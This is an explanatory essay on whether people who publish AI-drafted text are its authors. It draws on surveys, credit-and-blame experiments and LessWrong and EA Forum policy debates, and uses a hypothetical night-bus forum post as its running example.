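# Writing with AI: Authorship, Tool Use and the Printing-Press Analogy

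## What it means to draft a post with AI, and what an author is

AI drafting means having a language model write the sentences of a text that a person then publishes, edited or not. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to instructions. People now use these programs to write forum posts, essays and newspaper opinion pieces, and sign the results. People disagree about whether the person who typed the instructions, chose among the results and put a name on them is the author in the ordinary sense of the word.

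Machine-made prose long predates this disagreement. The historian McCray, in *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, recounts how Christopher Strachey got a computer in Manchester to compose love letters in the early 1950s by selecting randomly from about 70 words, and how the magazine *Omni* credited a 1981 science-fiction story to a program named RACTER. Those experiments made people ask whether a machine could be an author, and there is now wide agreement that it can't. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that the program can neither assert nor promise anything, and has no beliefs or intentions to express. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, describe a consensus among publishers that a model cannot take credit for a work because nobody can hold it responsible for one. The human user is a harder case, and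 Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, find no consensus on whether people who produce text with a model are authors of that text.

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "author" to mean different things. The University of Calgary's *AI Is not an Author. You Are* (2025) advises students that they remain accountable for their work even if AI helped with it. In *Who's the author?* (2026), an educator presents a text that ChatGPT wrote from his prompts about an Umberto Eco novel and his own trouble with AI in student assignments. He thinks the text captures his ideas, perhaps better than he could have, but calling himself its author feels "utterly wrong" to him. In Thought Cloud's *How do you know I am a human?*, the blogger says he will use whatever tool conveys his ideas, as long as they are his own. The three may not disagree at all. The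 university means whoever must answer for the text, the educator means whoever put the words together, and the blogger means whoever did the thinking.

### How a prompt becomes a draft

A prompt is everything a person gives the model before it writes: the instruction itself, plus any notes, rough draft or sample of earlier prose that goes in with it. The program cuts this material into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. McCray likens this to a radically more powerful version of a phone's autocomplete. For a prompt $p$ and a draft made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the probability of getting exactly that draft is

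$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so changing a word in the opening sentence changes the probabilities for everything after it. An 800-word post takes about a thousand draws, one for each token, so running the same prompt twice normally produces two different posts.

An operator can switch off the random draw so that the program always takes the most probable token, but the text may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with randomness off and collected 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace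 as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts varied because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This can change a sum very slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally probable. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The variation is therefore partly due to engineering, and ordinary chat services add the random draw to it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences early on can cascade into different lines of reasoning in models that reason at length before answering.

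The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with something probable, given the text it trained on. It has to fill in nearly everything when the prompt is a single line, but fairly little when the prompt is a finished draft with the instruction "make this clearer."

### One post, made five ways

Suppose a woman publishes an 800-word forum post arguing that her town should keep its night bus. She could have made it in any of these ways:

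- A: She types the whole post by hand and runs a spell-checker over it.
- B: She dictates it, and a model tidies the transcript.
- C: She writes it in full, then has a model rewrite it.
- D: She gives a model ten bullet points, has it expand them into a post, and edits the result.
- E: She types a one-line prompt and pastes in what comes back.

Few people argue about the ends of this list. Thought Cloud considers it obvious that a post is still human after a spell-check, and that it isn't human if ChatGPT was asked for an interesting post on any topic it likes. The cases in between are harder to classify. The same blogger has tried typing out a long stream-of-consciousness argument and having a model organize it into a paper, which falls somewhere between C and D, and he is curious what readers would call that. The journal editors in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* mostly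 agreed that human authors must stay accountable, but they also struggled to identify the point where assistance turns into delegation. One question they raised was "How much drafting assistance is too much?"

In a survey reported in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to divide authorship between themselves and a partner who had helped with a piece of writing at work. The partner was a colleague for about half of them and an AI system for the rest. The researchers scored the answers from −3 (you are the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

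An AI partner that corrected spelling and grammar, as in A, scored an average of −2.74, which amounts to no credit for the AI. Improving clarity scored −2.04 and adjusting tone −1.83, enough for an acknowledgment. B and C are closest to these, although a full rewrite goes further than adjusting tone. Turning someone's notes and ideas into cohesive prose, which is close to D, scored −0.04, or equal authorship. Writing the complete text on request, as in E, scored 1.85, which made the AI the primary author.

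The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.50 for spelling (A), 0.90 for tone, 1.54 for turning notes into prose (D) and 1.67 for the complete text (E). Respondents largely agreed about A but differed widely on D and E, so the average of "equal authorship" for D reflects a range of opinions more than a consensus. All the respondents worked for one firm, and almost a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. The questions also addressed each respondent as the writer ("you're writing..."), which the researchers suspect led people to give themselves more credit.

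The method alone also doesn't determine what the person contributed. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether someone hands over the execution or the judgment, not on the amount of manual work, the share of automation, or who had the first idea or the final say. Suppose two people both follow method D. One throws out three drafts because each buries the point about hospital workers, then reorders the fourth, while the other only fixes a typo. On Cao's account, they have quite different relations to their posts, even though a list of procedures would put them under the same method.

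### Four senses of "author"

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2025) writes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that the modern status of author identifies where a work came from, assigns credit and blame for it, and provides a basis for ownership rights. Nobody had much reason to separate these functions as long as one person did the thinking and the typing. McCray remarks that only a few years ago it would have seemed bizarre to have to state that he wrote every word of his own book.

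AI drafting gives people a reason to separate four senses of "author". The *composer* is whoever chose the words and their order. The *originator* is whoever supplied the ideas and arguments. The *guarantor* is whoever answers for the text if it is wrong. The *legal owner* is whoever holds any copyright, which under US law covers only the human portions of a mixed work. The table marks each sense "yes" where the woman with the night-bus post clearly meets it and "disputed" where people can reasonably differ.

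| Method | Composer | Originator | Guarantor | Legal owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: types, spell-checks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: dictates, model tidies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C: writes, model rewrites | disputed | yes | yes | disputed |
| D: ten points, model expands, she edits | disputed | disputed | yes | disputed |
| E: one-line prompt, pastes | no | disputed | disputed | disputed |

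B is a "yes" under composer only if tidying means fixing punctuation and removing false starts. Once the model replaces her phrasing with smoother phrasing, she has moved to C. In C she did compose 800 words, but readers will never see many of them.

D is disputed under originator because bullet points rarely contain the whole argument. Say one of her points is that the last evening bus leaves at 22:40 and the next is that hospital shifts end at 23:00. The model may join them with a claim that nurses will quit if the night bus is cut. That argument is new and plausible, and she may never have thought of it until she read it in the draft. If she keeps it, people will disagree about whether it is hers, because some think that reading and accepting an argument is enough and others think she had to come up with it.

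Under E, even the guarantor column is unsettled. The woman's name is on the post and she has certainly taken on the duty to answer for it, but it is less certain that she can. Cao describes authorship as a position in the giving and asking of reasons, in which an author can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The woman in E can take her post down, but to defend its claim about ridership figures, she would have to find out what the claim rests on, much as a reader would.

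Literary theory has distrusted the figure of the author for about a century. Duman and colleagues review this tradition with machine-written text in mind, including the 1946 essay in which W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley held that an author's intention is neither an available nor a desirable standard for judging a literary work. That thesis is only about how to evaluate and interpret a text, and Duman and colleagues add that they do not mean to negate the writer's role in crafting it. A reader can follow the case for the night bus without thinking about the poster's intentions, but will still want to know whom to tell if the timetable in it is wrong.

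### Credit and responsibility

Authorship brings credit and responsibility, which are easy to confuse. Credit is praise for the skill, effort or originality behind a text. Responsibility is having to answer for its errors and harms. With method A the woman gets both in full. With the other methods she may not, and there is decent experimental evidence on how the public sees this.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, ran the same experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, with 1,802 participants in all. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In one version Robin writes the post manually with information from the internet, in another a standard language model such as ChatGPT writes it, and in a third the model was further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The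 post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

When Robin used a standard model instead of writing the useful post manually, Robin's credit for it fell by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore. Blame for the harmful post did not change significantly in the United States or China, but rose by 11 points in the United Kingdom. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

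Credit and blame differ here because they rest on different facts. Credit depends on how the good result came about, and people saw little of Robin's effort or creativity in a post that a model wrote. Carelessness is enough for blame, and publishing a harmful text without checking it is careless whoever wrote it. Members of the same research team had predicted this pattern in 2023 and called it "credit–blame asymmetry". The result for the personalized model also fits this explanation, since Robin got about as much credit there as for writing manually, as if the effort that went into the earlier writing still counted.

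Robin only skims the post in every version of the experiment, so the findings cover how people judge method E and hasty forms of D, but not how they would judge someone who spent an hour checking each sentence of a model's draft. The data are also from mid-2023, when far fewer people had used these programs. But attitudes may change slowly here. A repeat survey, summarized in UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026), found only minor change in public views of authorship between 2017/18 and 2024/25.

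People can also receive credit without responsibility, and in science they routinely do. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or review its content, approve the final version, and accept accountability for all aspects of it. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many credited authors in medical journals cannot meet the last requirement. A specialist in data analysis may deserve full credit for the analysis but understand little about the hypothesis being tested. In some large collaborations, Levy argues, no single person can answer for the whole paper. In the bus post example, if a friend thought up the ten points in D, the friend deserves some credit for the argument, but the woman who published the post is responsible for correcting it.

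How she feels about the post is a separate question. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) offers the working hypothesis that people who sense little influence over a work's contents will also feel less obliged to explain it, and may come to see the system as its source. Nobody has yet shown this for creative work; the nearest evidence comes from people sharing a task with a robot. The paper states that even if the hypothesis holds, a weak sense of influence does not excuse a publisher from checking the output. The woman in E may well feel that a wrong departure time was the model's mistake, but she was still responsible for checking the timetable.

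## The case for treating AI drafting as tool use

Many defenders of AI drafting describe the model as a tool and the person using it as the author. The journalist Ingram, in *Using AI to write isn't always wrong and other heresies*, calls AI "just another tool", like the typewriter or the internet. On this view, the woman with the night-bus post is its author whether she typed every word (method A) or had a model expand her ten points (method D), as long as she did the thinking and stands by the result. Defenders give four reasons for this view, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

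### The ideas are the writer's

Some defenders start from the premise that people want a good argument from an argumentative post. They hold that thinking up an argument and writing the sentences are separate activities, and that the thinking is what makes someone an author. Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, argues that people once had to do both only because "there was no alternative." Dawn Drescher makes a similar point in a comment on Tremlett and Francis's (2026) *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, which sets out AI rules for the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Drescher cares whether the ideas are good and finds it irrelevant who does the typing.

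Academic practice gives this argument some support. Hurshman and colleagues note that the senior author of a research paper may guide the project, set its scope and vouch for its integrity without writing any of it. They argue that using a model can, under specific conditions, be a form of senior authorship, even when the model generates complete drafts. A commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* made a similar argument about Jan Kulveit, who had credited Claude with writing two of his posts. The commenter found it plausible that Kulveit edited very little because he had already contributed so much in conversation with the model.

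One objection is that readers can't judge every idea on its merits, because they first have to decide what to read. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), says that if an expert generated a text, that is evidence that its view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than if a model generated it. Stafiniak replies that good prose was never a reliable sign of good thinking, since academic philosophy is full of elegant writing around muddled ideas. That is a fair point about style, but Schwitzgebel's point is about who produced the text. An expert who gives a model detailed notes and checks the result provides some of the evidence Schwitzgebel wants, although readers would need to know that the expert did this.

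The other objection is that ideas and sentences can't be fully separated. If the woman wrote in her notes that the hospital may lose some nurses without the bus, and the model changes "may" to "will", the topic and the reasoning are the same but she is now making a stronger claim.

### The dispute over the NATO post

This second objection came up in an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. A post titled *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* argued that drone warfare had put the alliance at its worst military disadvantage since 1949. Habryka, a moderator, asked the author to flag text this close to model output in future and put it in expandable sections. He found the post useful but objected to "dressing it up as human writing", and said the site would have rejected it from a new user.

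The author made four points in his defense:

- The text was not raw or lightly edited output, because all the facts and the overall structure came from a handwritten draft.
- The model had helped with flowing prose, which takes him a lot of time. Spending hours removing every sign of AI would defeat the purpose of using it.
- Even if the model had generated the facts too, the quality would not suffer as long as he checked them carefully by hand.
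- The guidelines were unclear. If a label was enough, he would label everything he wrote as AI content and let readers decide whether to trust his judgment.

Habryka disagreed that the prose was only a surface layer. He had learned from handling such complaints every day that a model asked to turn a draft into prose will add many "facts" of its own. Qualifiers and logical connectors often carry more information than the facts, and he couldn't tell whether the author meant them or the model had made them up. He largely accepted the third point. He wrote that models are good at generating facts and that the future of writing is AI, but that they were not yet better than the median LessWrong commenter at the kind of writing the site is for. He wanted authors to label human and AI text separately and explain how they connect. Marking human writing as AI would also break the rules.

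The author was surprised at such a hard line. He described the main use of AI as producing a draft, revising it several times and editing by hand at the end, and he bet that a large fraction of LessWrong posts already involved AI help. Habryka was very confident that a softer rule would either collapse the platform or drastically change how it works. The site was getting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and he linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. Habryka also said that "making prose flow is not the hard part of writing." He was happy for people to think with AI but wanted their statements of confidence to be their own. He allowed an exception for writers who got the text to sound like them and stood behind it as they would their own words.

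Another reader downvoted the post for being indistinguishable from unedited ChatGPT output. The author replied that he had spent many hours on it, that his handwritten draft had outlined every technical point, and that he had followed the subject for several years. He asked, "Why walk when you can bike?" In response, a commenter cited the forum's guideline at the time, which required at least one minute of work per 50 words and ruled out the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The same comment compared posting raw AI output to sending a delivery robot to a meetup to talk for you. The author calculated that his post of about 1,000 words required 20 minutes of work and said he had spent at least three hours drafting it.

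The three hours and the handwritten draft show that the author had something to say, but they don't settle Habryka's point about confidence. The post describes NATO's decline as "the most dramatic power shift since World War II", and one critic listed mistakes that together "severely overstate the case". Readers can't tell whether that superlative came from the handwritten draft or the model. The author could answer that he read the phrase and meant it, but then he would be relying on his endorsement of the text as well as on having supplied the ideas.

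### Brad West's objection to policing the drafting

Brad West, another commenter on the EA Forum, asks why drafting should matter so much. He objects that a rule about drafting misses many bad uses of AI and catches many good ones. Someone can accept a model's mistaken research or bad reasoning and then write it up in his own words, while someone else can check the research and reasoning and revise the wording with a model many times until it is clear.

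West was replying to Nick Laing, who wouldn't want a warning on a post if a model did most of the research but a person wrote the words. Laing called West's view reasonable but said it wasn't what mattered to him. He wants to know that he is talking with a person without an AI in between. He also thinks readers can judge from the text whether an argument is good, and their votes will reflect that, but they can't tell whose words they are reading.

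I think West is right that the way someone drafted a text is a poor test of its quality.

LessWrong's newer rules, announced in March 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, have the gap he describes. Authors must label text that a model wrote and a person edited, but not text that a person wrote using facts and arguments found with a model's help. One commenter on the announcement thought knowing about the AI research was far more important than knowing about the AI wording. Laing's reason for caring about the drafting still applies, because he would want to know whose words he was reading even if the post were excellent.

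### Standing behind the text

According to the endorsement argument, whoever checks a text and takes responsibility for it is its author, no matter who chose the words. This assumes that authorship mainly means taking responsibility for a text, and that a careful person can find and remove everything she doesn't mean. If so, once the woman has verified the ridership figures and changed "will" back to "may", her post commits her to the same claims as one she typed herself.

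Several people outside LessWrong apply a similar standard. Schuklenk (2026) argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that accountability comes from submitting a paper under a guarantor's name, whoever composed it. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a thread on the Swift programming language's forum, a moderator expected the coming policy to allow AI help with posts as long as people take personal responsibility for the result. Vasco Grilo, on the EA Forum, cares more about holding people accountable for what they publish than about how much of it a model wrote.

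But a person can answer for something without having written it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) makes this point about software: a programmer who takes over the maintenance of existing code does not become its author, and reviewing code can affect whether it is released without changing the code. In the same way, the woman who endorses her post takes responsibility for it but does not become its writer. Schuklenk's argument doesn't require her to be the writer, since he leaves the question of who deserves credit to funders and to hiring and promotion committees. A defender who says that checking a text amounts to authoring it is making a stronger claim than Schuklenk's.

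### Neel Nanda's offer

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models (interpretability), often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice, and then edits the result. He asked whether LessWrong's new rules would require him to put a whole post written this way in a labeled block. That would have applied to several of his popular posts, and he said he would have either broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. He suggested letting authors choose from a range of tags showing how much AI was involved.

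The reply was that a spectrum would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. The site wanted posts to remain testimony, statements of what the writer actually believes or has experienced. If a model writes "I was surprised by X", readers can't learn from a "50% AI written" label whether anyone was surprised. Nanda then offered a different label, meaning that he stood by the content "as much as if I'd written it myself". He explained that most of the phrasing was his and that he would cut anything the model added that he considered false testimony.

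One respondent didn't trust people to judge this correctly, especially as models become more persuasive. Nanda asked why the policy would matter if the site didn't trust the user. A moderator said Nanda's wording roughly matched his own standard, but he had been surprised by how bad people are at judging whether they meet it. He said authors could message the moderators for a second opinion before publishing. When asked whether this was mainly a problem with new users, he said established users made the mistake too, less often but still too often.

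The dispute over Nanda's own posts ended amicably. The moderator said he hadn't considered transcription when thinking about the policy, and that a lightly edited transcript needed no label. The four posts Nanda had linked looked fine, and all scored 0.0 on the site's AI detector.

Another writer in the thread was two-thirds of the way through a long series made from dictation that Claude had cleaned up, and had not noticed the model adding or omitting points. In a later update, the writer called the transcripts "basically useless" and reported redoing everything by hand. The writer mostly blamed the dictation, which had not explained enough for other readers, so this isn't a case of a model inserting false beliefs. It does illustrate the problem with self-assessment, since someone can sincerely approve a text and change their mind on a closer reading.

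The moderators relied on their own experience and gave no error rate, but the EA Forum's moderators report something similar. When that site asked authors to disclose AI use, Tremlett and Francis saw low-effort AI posts that opened by claiming the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. Endorsement may be a good standard for a careful writer to apply to herself, but a reader who sees only the statement can't tell her from a careless one.

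### No obvious place to draw the line

The continuity argument ranks writing tools by how much they do. Hardly anyone thinks a spell-checker makes a writer less of an author. A grammar tool that rewords a clause, a program that tidies dictation and a model that redrafts a paragraph each do a little more than the one before. If no single step stops the writer from being an author, any cutoff looks arbitrary. The NATO post made this complaint, saying that the rules condemned common practice unless LessWrong kept a "one-drop" rule for AI assistance. The phrase refers to the American racial rule that classified anyone with any known African ancestry as Black.

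Ingram points out that nobody discloses using Google's search algorithms to choose an angle for a story, and asks whether help from a fellow editor or a transcription service should count. He also quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who says people who have used Google have already let an algorithm shape how they think, so the argument is only about where to draw the line. She draws it at outlining and writing, which she does without AI.

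But the same reasoning would make the woman in E an author for pasting in the answer to a one-line prompt. Small steps can add up to a large difference. Ingram himself thinks AI is "probably doing too much of the work" for a *Fortune* writer who published more than 600 stories in well under a year and often has AI turn press releases into articles for him to edit.

Some steps may also be larger than others. In He, Houde and Weisz's workplace survey, respondents on average gave an AI only an acknowledgment for adjusting tone but equal authorship for turning notes into prose. A full rewrite might fall in between, so the change could be more gradual than these results suggest.

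Defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that a difference exists but nobody can write a workable rule for it. LessWrong allows a model to suggest changes to a few scattered sentences but not to rewrite several in a row, and its footnote on what counts as substantial editing reads "We'll know it when we see it." One commenter worried that the ban on borrowing a model's language would catch people who discuss a topic with a model and then write the whole post by hand. The moderators clarified that they meant whole phrases, not individual terms. Another commenter said that good writing made jointly with AI almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. These complaints are a reason to prefer graded labels, as Nanda wanted, but they don't show that every degree of help is the same.

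### The text that nobody would otherwise write

Stafiniak thinks the real choice for many people is "between AI-written and unwritten," rather than between an AI-written text and one they wrote unaided, which is the comparison critics of AI drafting often make. He had been thinking about philosophy of mind for years, but with a full-time job he could not turn his notes into publishable prose. With Claude, he was producing about one article a day. This argument assumes that the text has some value and that its writer would not have produced it without AI.

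The case of James Miller, an economist at Smith College, is harder to dismiss. In *James Miller's Shortform*, he reports that LessWrong automatically rejected an article he had written with AI help. He had been writing there since the site began, and had come to rely on AI for writing after a stroke two years earlier. Habryka said he was sorry about the stroke and told him to put the text in a labeled block. Miller tried, but got a message that he had already submitted the article, and he remarked that the procedure isn't easy for non-programmers. Another user praised one of his earlier AI-assisted articles and doubted that he could have written it without that help.

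People writing in a second language are in a similar position. One use the EA Forum's policy recommends is for a non-native speaker to have a model redraft a post and say so in a note. David T, a commenter there, understands the appeal but would rather read such a person's own thoughts with a few grammar errors than have them mixed with similar ideas that aren't theirs. He argues that the person could publish something rougher, so AI prose isn't the only alternative to silence. That seems right for many second-language writers, and for some busy writers who could post their notes. It is less convincing for Miller, and Stafiniak would add that experts often struggle to put connected ideas in an order that a newcomer can follow.

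West values AI drafting partly because it enables contributions that would not otherwise happen. Those contributions don't necessarily benefit readers, though. Laing would give up some decent posts to keep human voices on the forum, and LessWrong's moderators have to sort through the extra submissions.

The unwritten-text argument is also about whether a text should exist, which is separate from who its author is. Stafiniak, who describes his role as closer to curation than to traditional authorship, attributes every article on his blog to Claude. He concedes in a postscript that mixed prose makes it harder for readers to tell how firmly he holds a claim, and that disclosing the method doesn't fully fix this. Miller asked for more than a labeled block. He wanted to publish under his own name, with a sentence in the essay acknowledging AI's help.

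## The case that AI-drafted text is not the writer's own testimony

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT, argues that people who read each other's words care mainly about the mind that produced them. TsviBT holds that, as of 2025, a model's text has no such mind behind it, so it can't do for readers what human writing does, and nobody should share it as though a person had written it. The moderator who announced LessWrong's current LLM policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* took much of the reasoning from this essay.

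This counts against the defense that supplying the ideas makes someone an author. On TsviBT's view, the woman with the night-bus post could have supplied every idea in it and still not given readers what they wanted.

### Why the same words can deserve different responses

TsviBT rejects the objection that text "screens off" thought. According to this objection, readers see only the text, so if the woman typed her 800 words and a neighbor got the same 800 words from a model, the two posts should affect readers identically.

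The phrase comes from probability theory. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second tells you nothing more about the question you care about. Call the text $T$, the thinking that produced it $M$, and the reader's question $Q$. Text screens off thought when

$$P(Q \mid T, M) = P(Q \mid T).$$

Suppose the post contains the sentence "I waited 50 minutes at the stop after my shift last Tuesday," and the reader wants to know whether anyone did. She should become more confident if she learns that a nurse typed the sentence from memory, and much less confident if she learns that a model added it to make the post more vivid. The words are the same in both cases, so the equation fails for this question.

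One commenter objected that two identical texts would not arise by chance, and that he or she cares about the process that made them the same. This is a good point about a long, unusual text, which a person could only get from a model by steering it heavily, but it is weaker for a short personal story. TsviBT replied that a model can invent a plausible story that happens to be true of some of the people who post it, and that he wants to know who would have told it without the model.

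He also doubts that the texts would be identical in practice. Word choice, emphasis and the phrases that connect claims reveal how a person is thinking about a subject. Each reader might lose only a little when a model makes those choices, but a post may have a thousand readers, and the losses add up.

### What an assertion commits a person to

TsviBT's positive argument is about what people imply when they assert something. People can't check most of what others tell them, so they have to rely on each other. A speaker who asserts a claim implies that the words mean roughly what the listener takes them to mean, that the claim is relevant, and that it is the speaker's real view. The speaker also implies that they reached that view in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that they are willing to keep thinking about it if asked. TsviBT summarizes this as "this is a good thing for me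 to say right now."

Listeners keep track of how these assertions turn out for each person and subject, so you might trust one friend about math and another about photography. This only works if people can't erase their mistakes from the record. A writer who was wrong can admit it, but TsviBT thinks that saying afterwards that the post was only AI text, and that nobody should have taken it seriously, amounts to lying about the record.

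A writer who asserts something also invites questions about it. TsviBT wants to be able to ask her for examples, definitions, the possibilities she rejected, and what she is least sure of. Suppose a reader asks the woman why she thinks nurses will quit if the town cuts the night bus. If the claim is her own, she can say that a friend on the ward told her, or that she was guessing. If the model added the claim while joining two of her bullet points, she can look for a reason now, but she has no original reason to report.

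Questions also let people trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David decides that a group should shut Alice out because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has only one witness, though he thought he had two. Text from a model could create the same problem on a larger scale. If five residents post in favor of the night bus and all got the claim about nurses from the same model, the town council may think it has heard from five people who know something about hospital staffing.

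In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions in the standard theories of testimony: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a listener can trust in a sense that allows for betrayal. A machine meets none of these conditions, so under these theories its text can be useful and accurate without being testimony. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons, although she accepts that a passenger has good grounds to believe them.

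Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seem much like a person's. A chatbot's answer fits this category, but the night-bus post doesn't, because the woman prompted the text, chose it and put her name on it.

### No mind, or someone else's mind

TsviBT's strongest claim is that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason." Many commenters on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* disputed this. One argued that a model can only write by simulating some character, so someone simulated is always writing. Another thought that interacting with a model was enough to contradict the claim. TsviBT answered that he had no strong reason to deny that models have the mental states needed for grammar or for facts like the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack the deeper mental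 states that produce new concepts, and he cares far more about those states.

TsviBT had also written that no mind behind the text investigates or corrects itself. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5 already corrected its own work and looked up information on hard enough tasks. TsviBT clarified that he meant the kind of investigation that ends in interesting new concepts. This claim is much narrower than the one in the essay, and it is less secure now that models contribute to new mathematics.

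LessWrong's rules don't depend on whether models have minds. The moderator who announced them wrote that nobody has to be confident that models lack minds, since it is "merely sufficient that someone else produced the text." The top comment on the essay makes the same point: even if models turn out to have minds, their text "is not your testimony." If the woman's cousin had written the post, it would certainly have a mind behind it, but readers would still be wrong to take it as a report of what the woman thinks.

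The moderator compares this with plagiarism. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. If someone asks her why she is so confident of a claim, the honest answer may be that she didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident.

The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to support a rule against presenting a model's text as your own. It leaves open whether a model's text might be worth reading when credited to the model. LessWrong allows such text in labeled blocks.

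It also isn't quite right to say that the text is not her testimony. Freiman quotes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's definition, on which a person testifies to something if she reasonably intends to communicate it *or* if others reasonably take her to be communicating it. A signed post meets the second condition, so the woman has testified that nurses will quit, whether or not she noticed the sentence. This agrees with TsviBT's view that she can't disown it later. A better complaint is that she has given testimony that she may not believe and can't back up. That complaint doesn't apply if she believes every sentence and can back each one up, which is the case defenders of endorsement have in mind.

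Another LessWrong moderator thinks a writer implicitly vouches for each statement as interesting and worth adding to a wider conversation, whether or not it is the writer's opinion. He cares more about this than about false "I" statements. A post could be accurate and sincerely endorsed and still fall short, for example if the model padded it with true but pointless background about the history of buses.

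### The Collatz number and the veterans' stories

Some people on LessWrong had suggested that AI text is fine as long as nobody can tell. A commenter on the essay answered with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from its author's interviews with Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. If both turned out to be a model's output, the number would be just as valuable but the accounts would be worthless, whether or not readers could have detected the model.

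The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1. A counterexample would either get stuck in some other loop or grow forever. Running the procedure could never show that a sequence grows forever, so the number, which the commenter calls easily verifiable, must lead to a loop short enough for a computer to follow all the way around.

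Anyone could check such a number without knowing where it came from, so the thought behind the text is irrelevant to judging whether the conjecture is false. The veterans' accounts, however, are evidence only because particular men were there and later talked about it, and nothing on the page can establish that.

The full Collatz conjecture is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics by AI agents, but something close to the commenter's case has happened with another problem. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July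 2026 and announced it in a social media post.

Nobody had to rely on his claim or the model's output, because mathematicians had verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Roytburg's article also raises the question of how much the result is worth if people can't understand how the AI found it. Readers don't need that understanding to know whether the conjecture is true, but mathematicians need it to use the same approach on another problem. TsviBT's interest in the thinking behind a text is therefore somewhat relevant even here.

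Most posts mix the two kinds of statement. Readers can check the night-bus timetable against the operator's website, but they have to trust the woman about her 50-minute wait. One commenter complained that the essay ignores this, arguing that what matters in most communication is how well the text matches the world. TsviBT largely agreed, but thought the commenter had left out important cases.

### Buck's curated post

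The commenter who imagined the two posts was also thinking of a real one by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who posts as Buck. It was about how religious communities might use AI to keep out the rest of the world's ideas for centuries. LessWrong curated the post, meaning the site chose to recommend it to readers. Buck said that Claude Opus 4.1 had substantially written it. He had given the model a detailed outline, an older draft with a different structure and an earlier essay as a sample of his style. After some back and forth, he substantially edited the result himself.

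The commenter found many uses of "I think" in the post, which seemed fairly innocent, and two statements much closer to the veterans' stories. In one, Buck says he spent time online unsupervised as a teenager and found it good for him. In the other, he says many people he knows are more optimistic than he is, and gives their reasons. If Claude had made these up, the post would have misled readers about his life and the people he knows.

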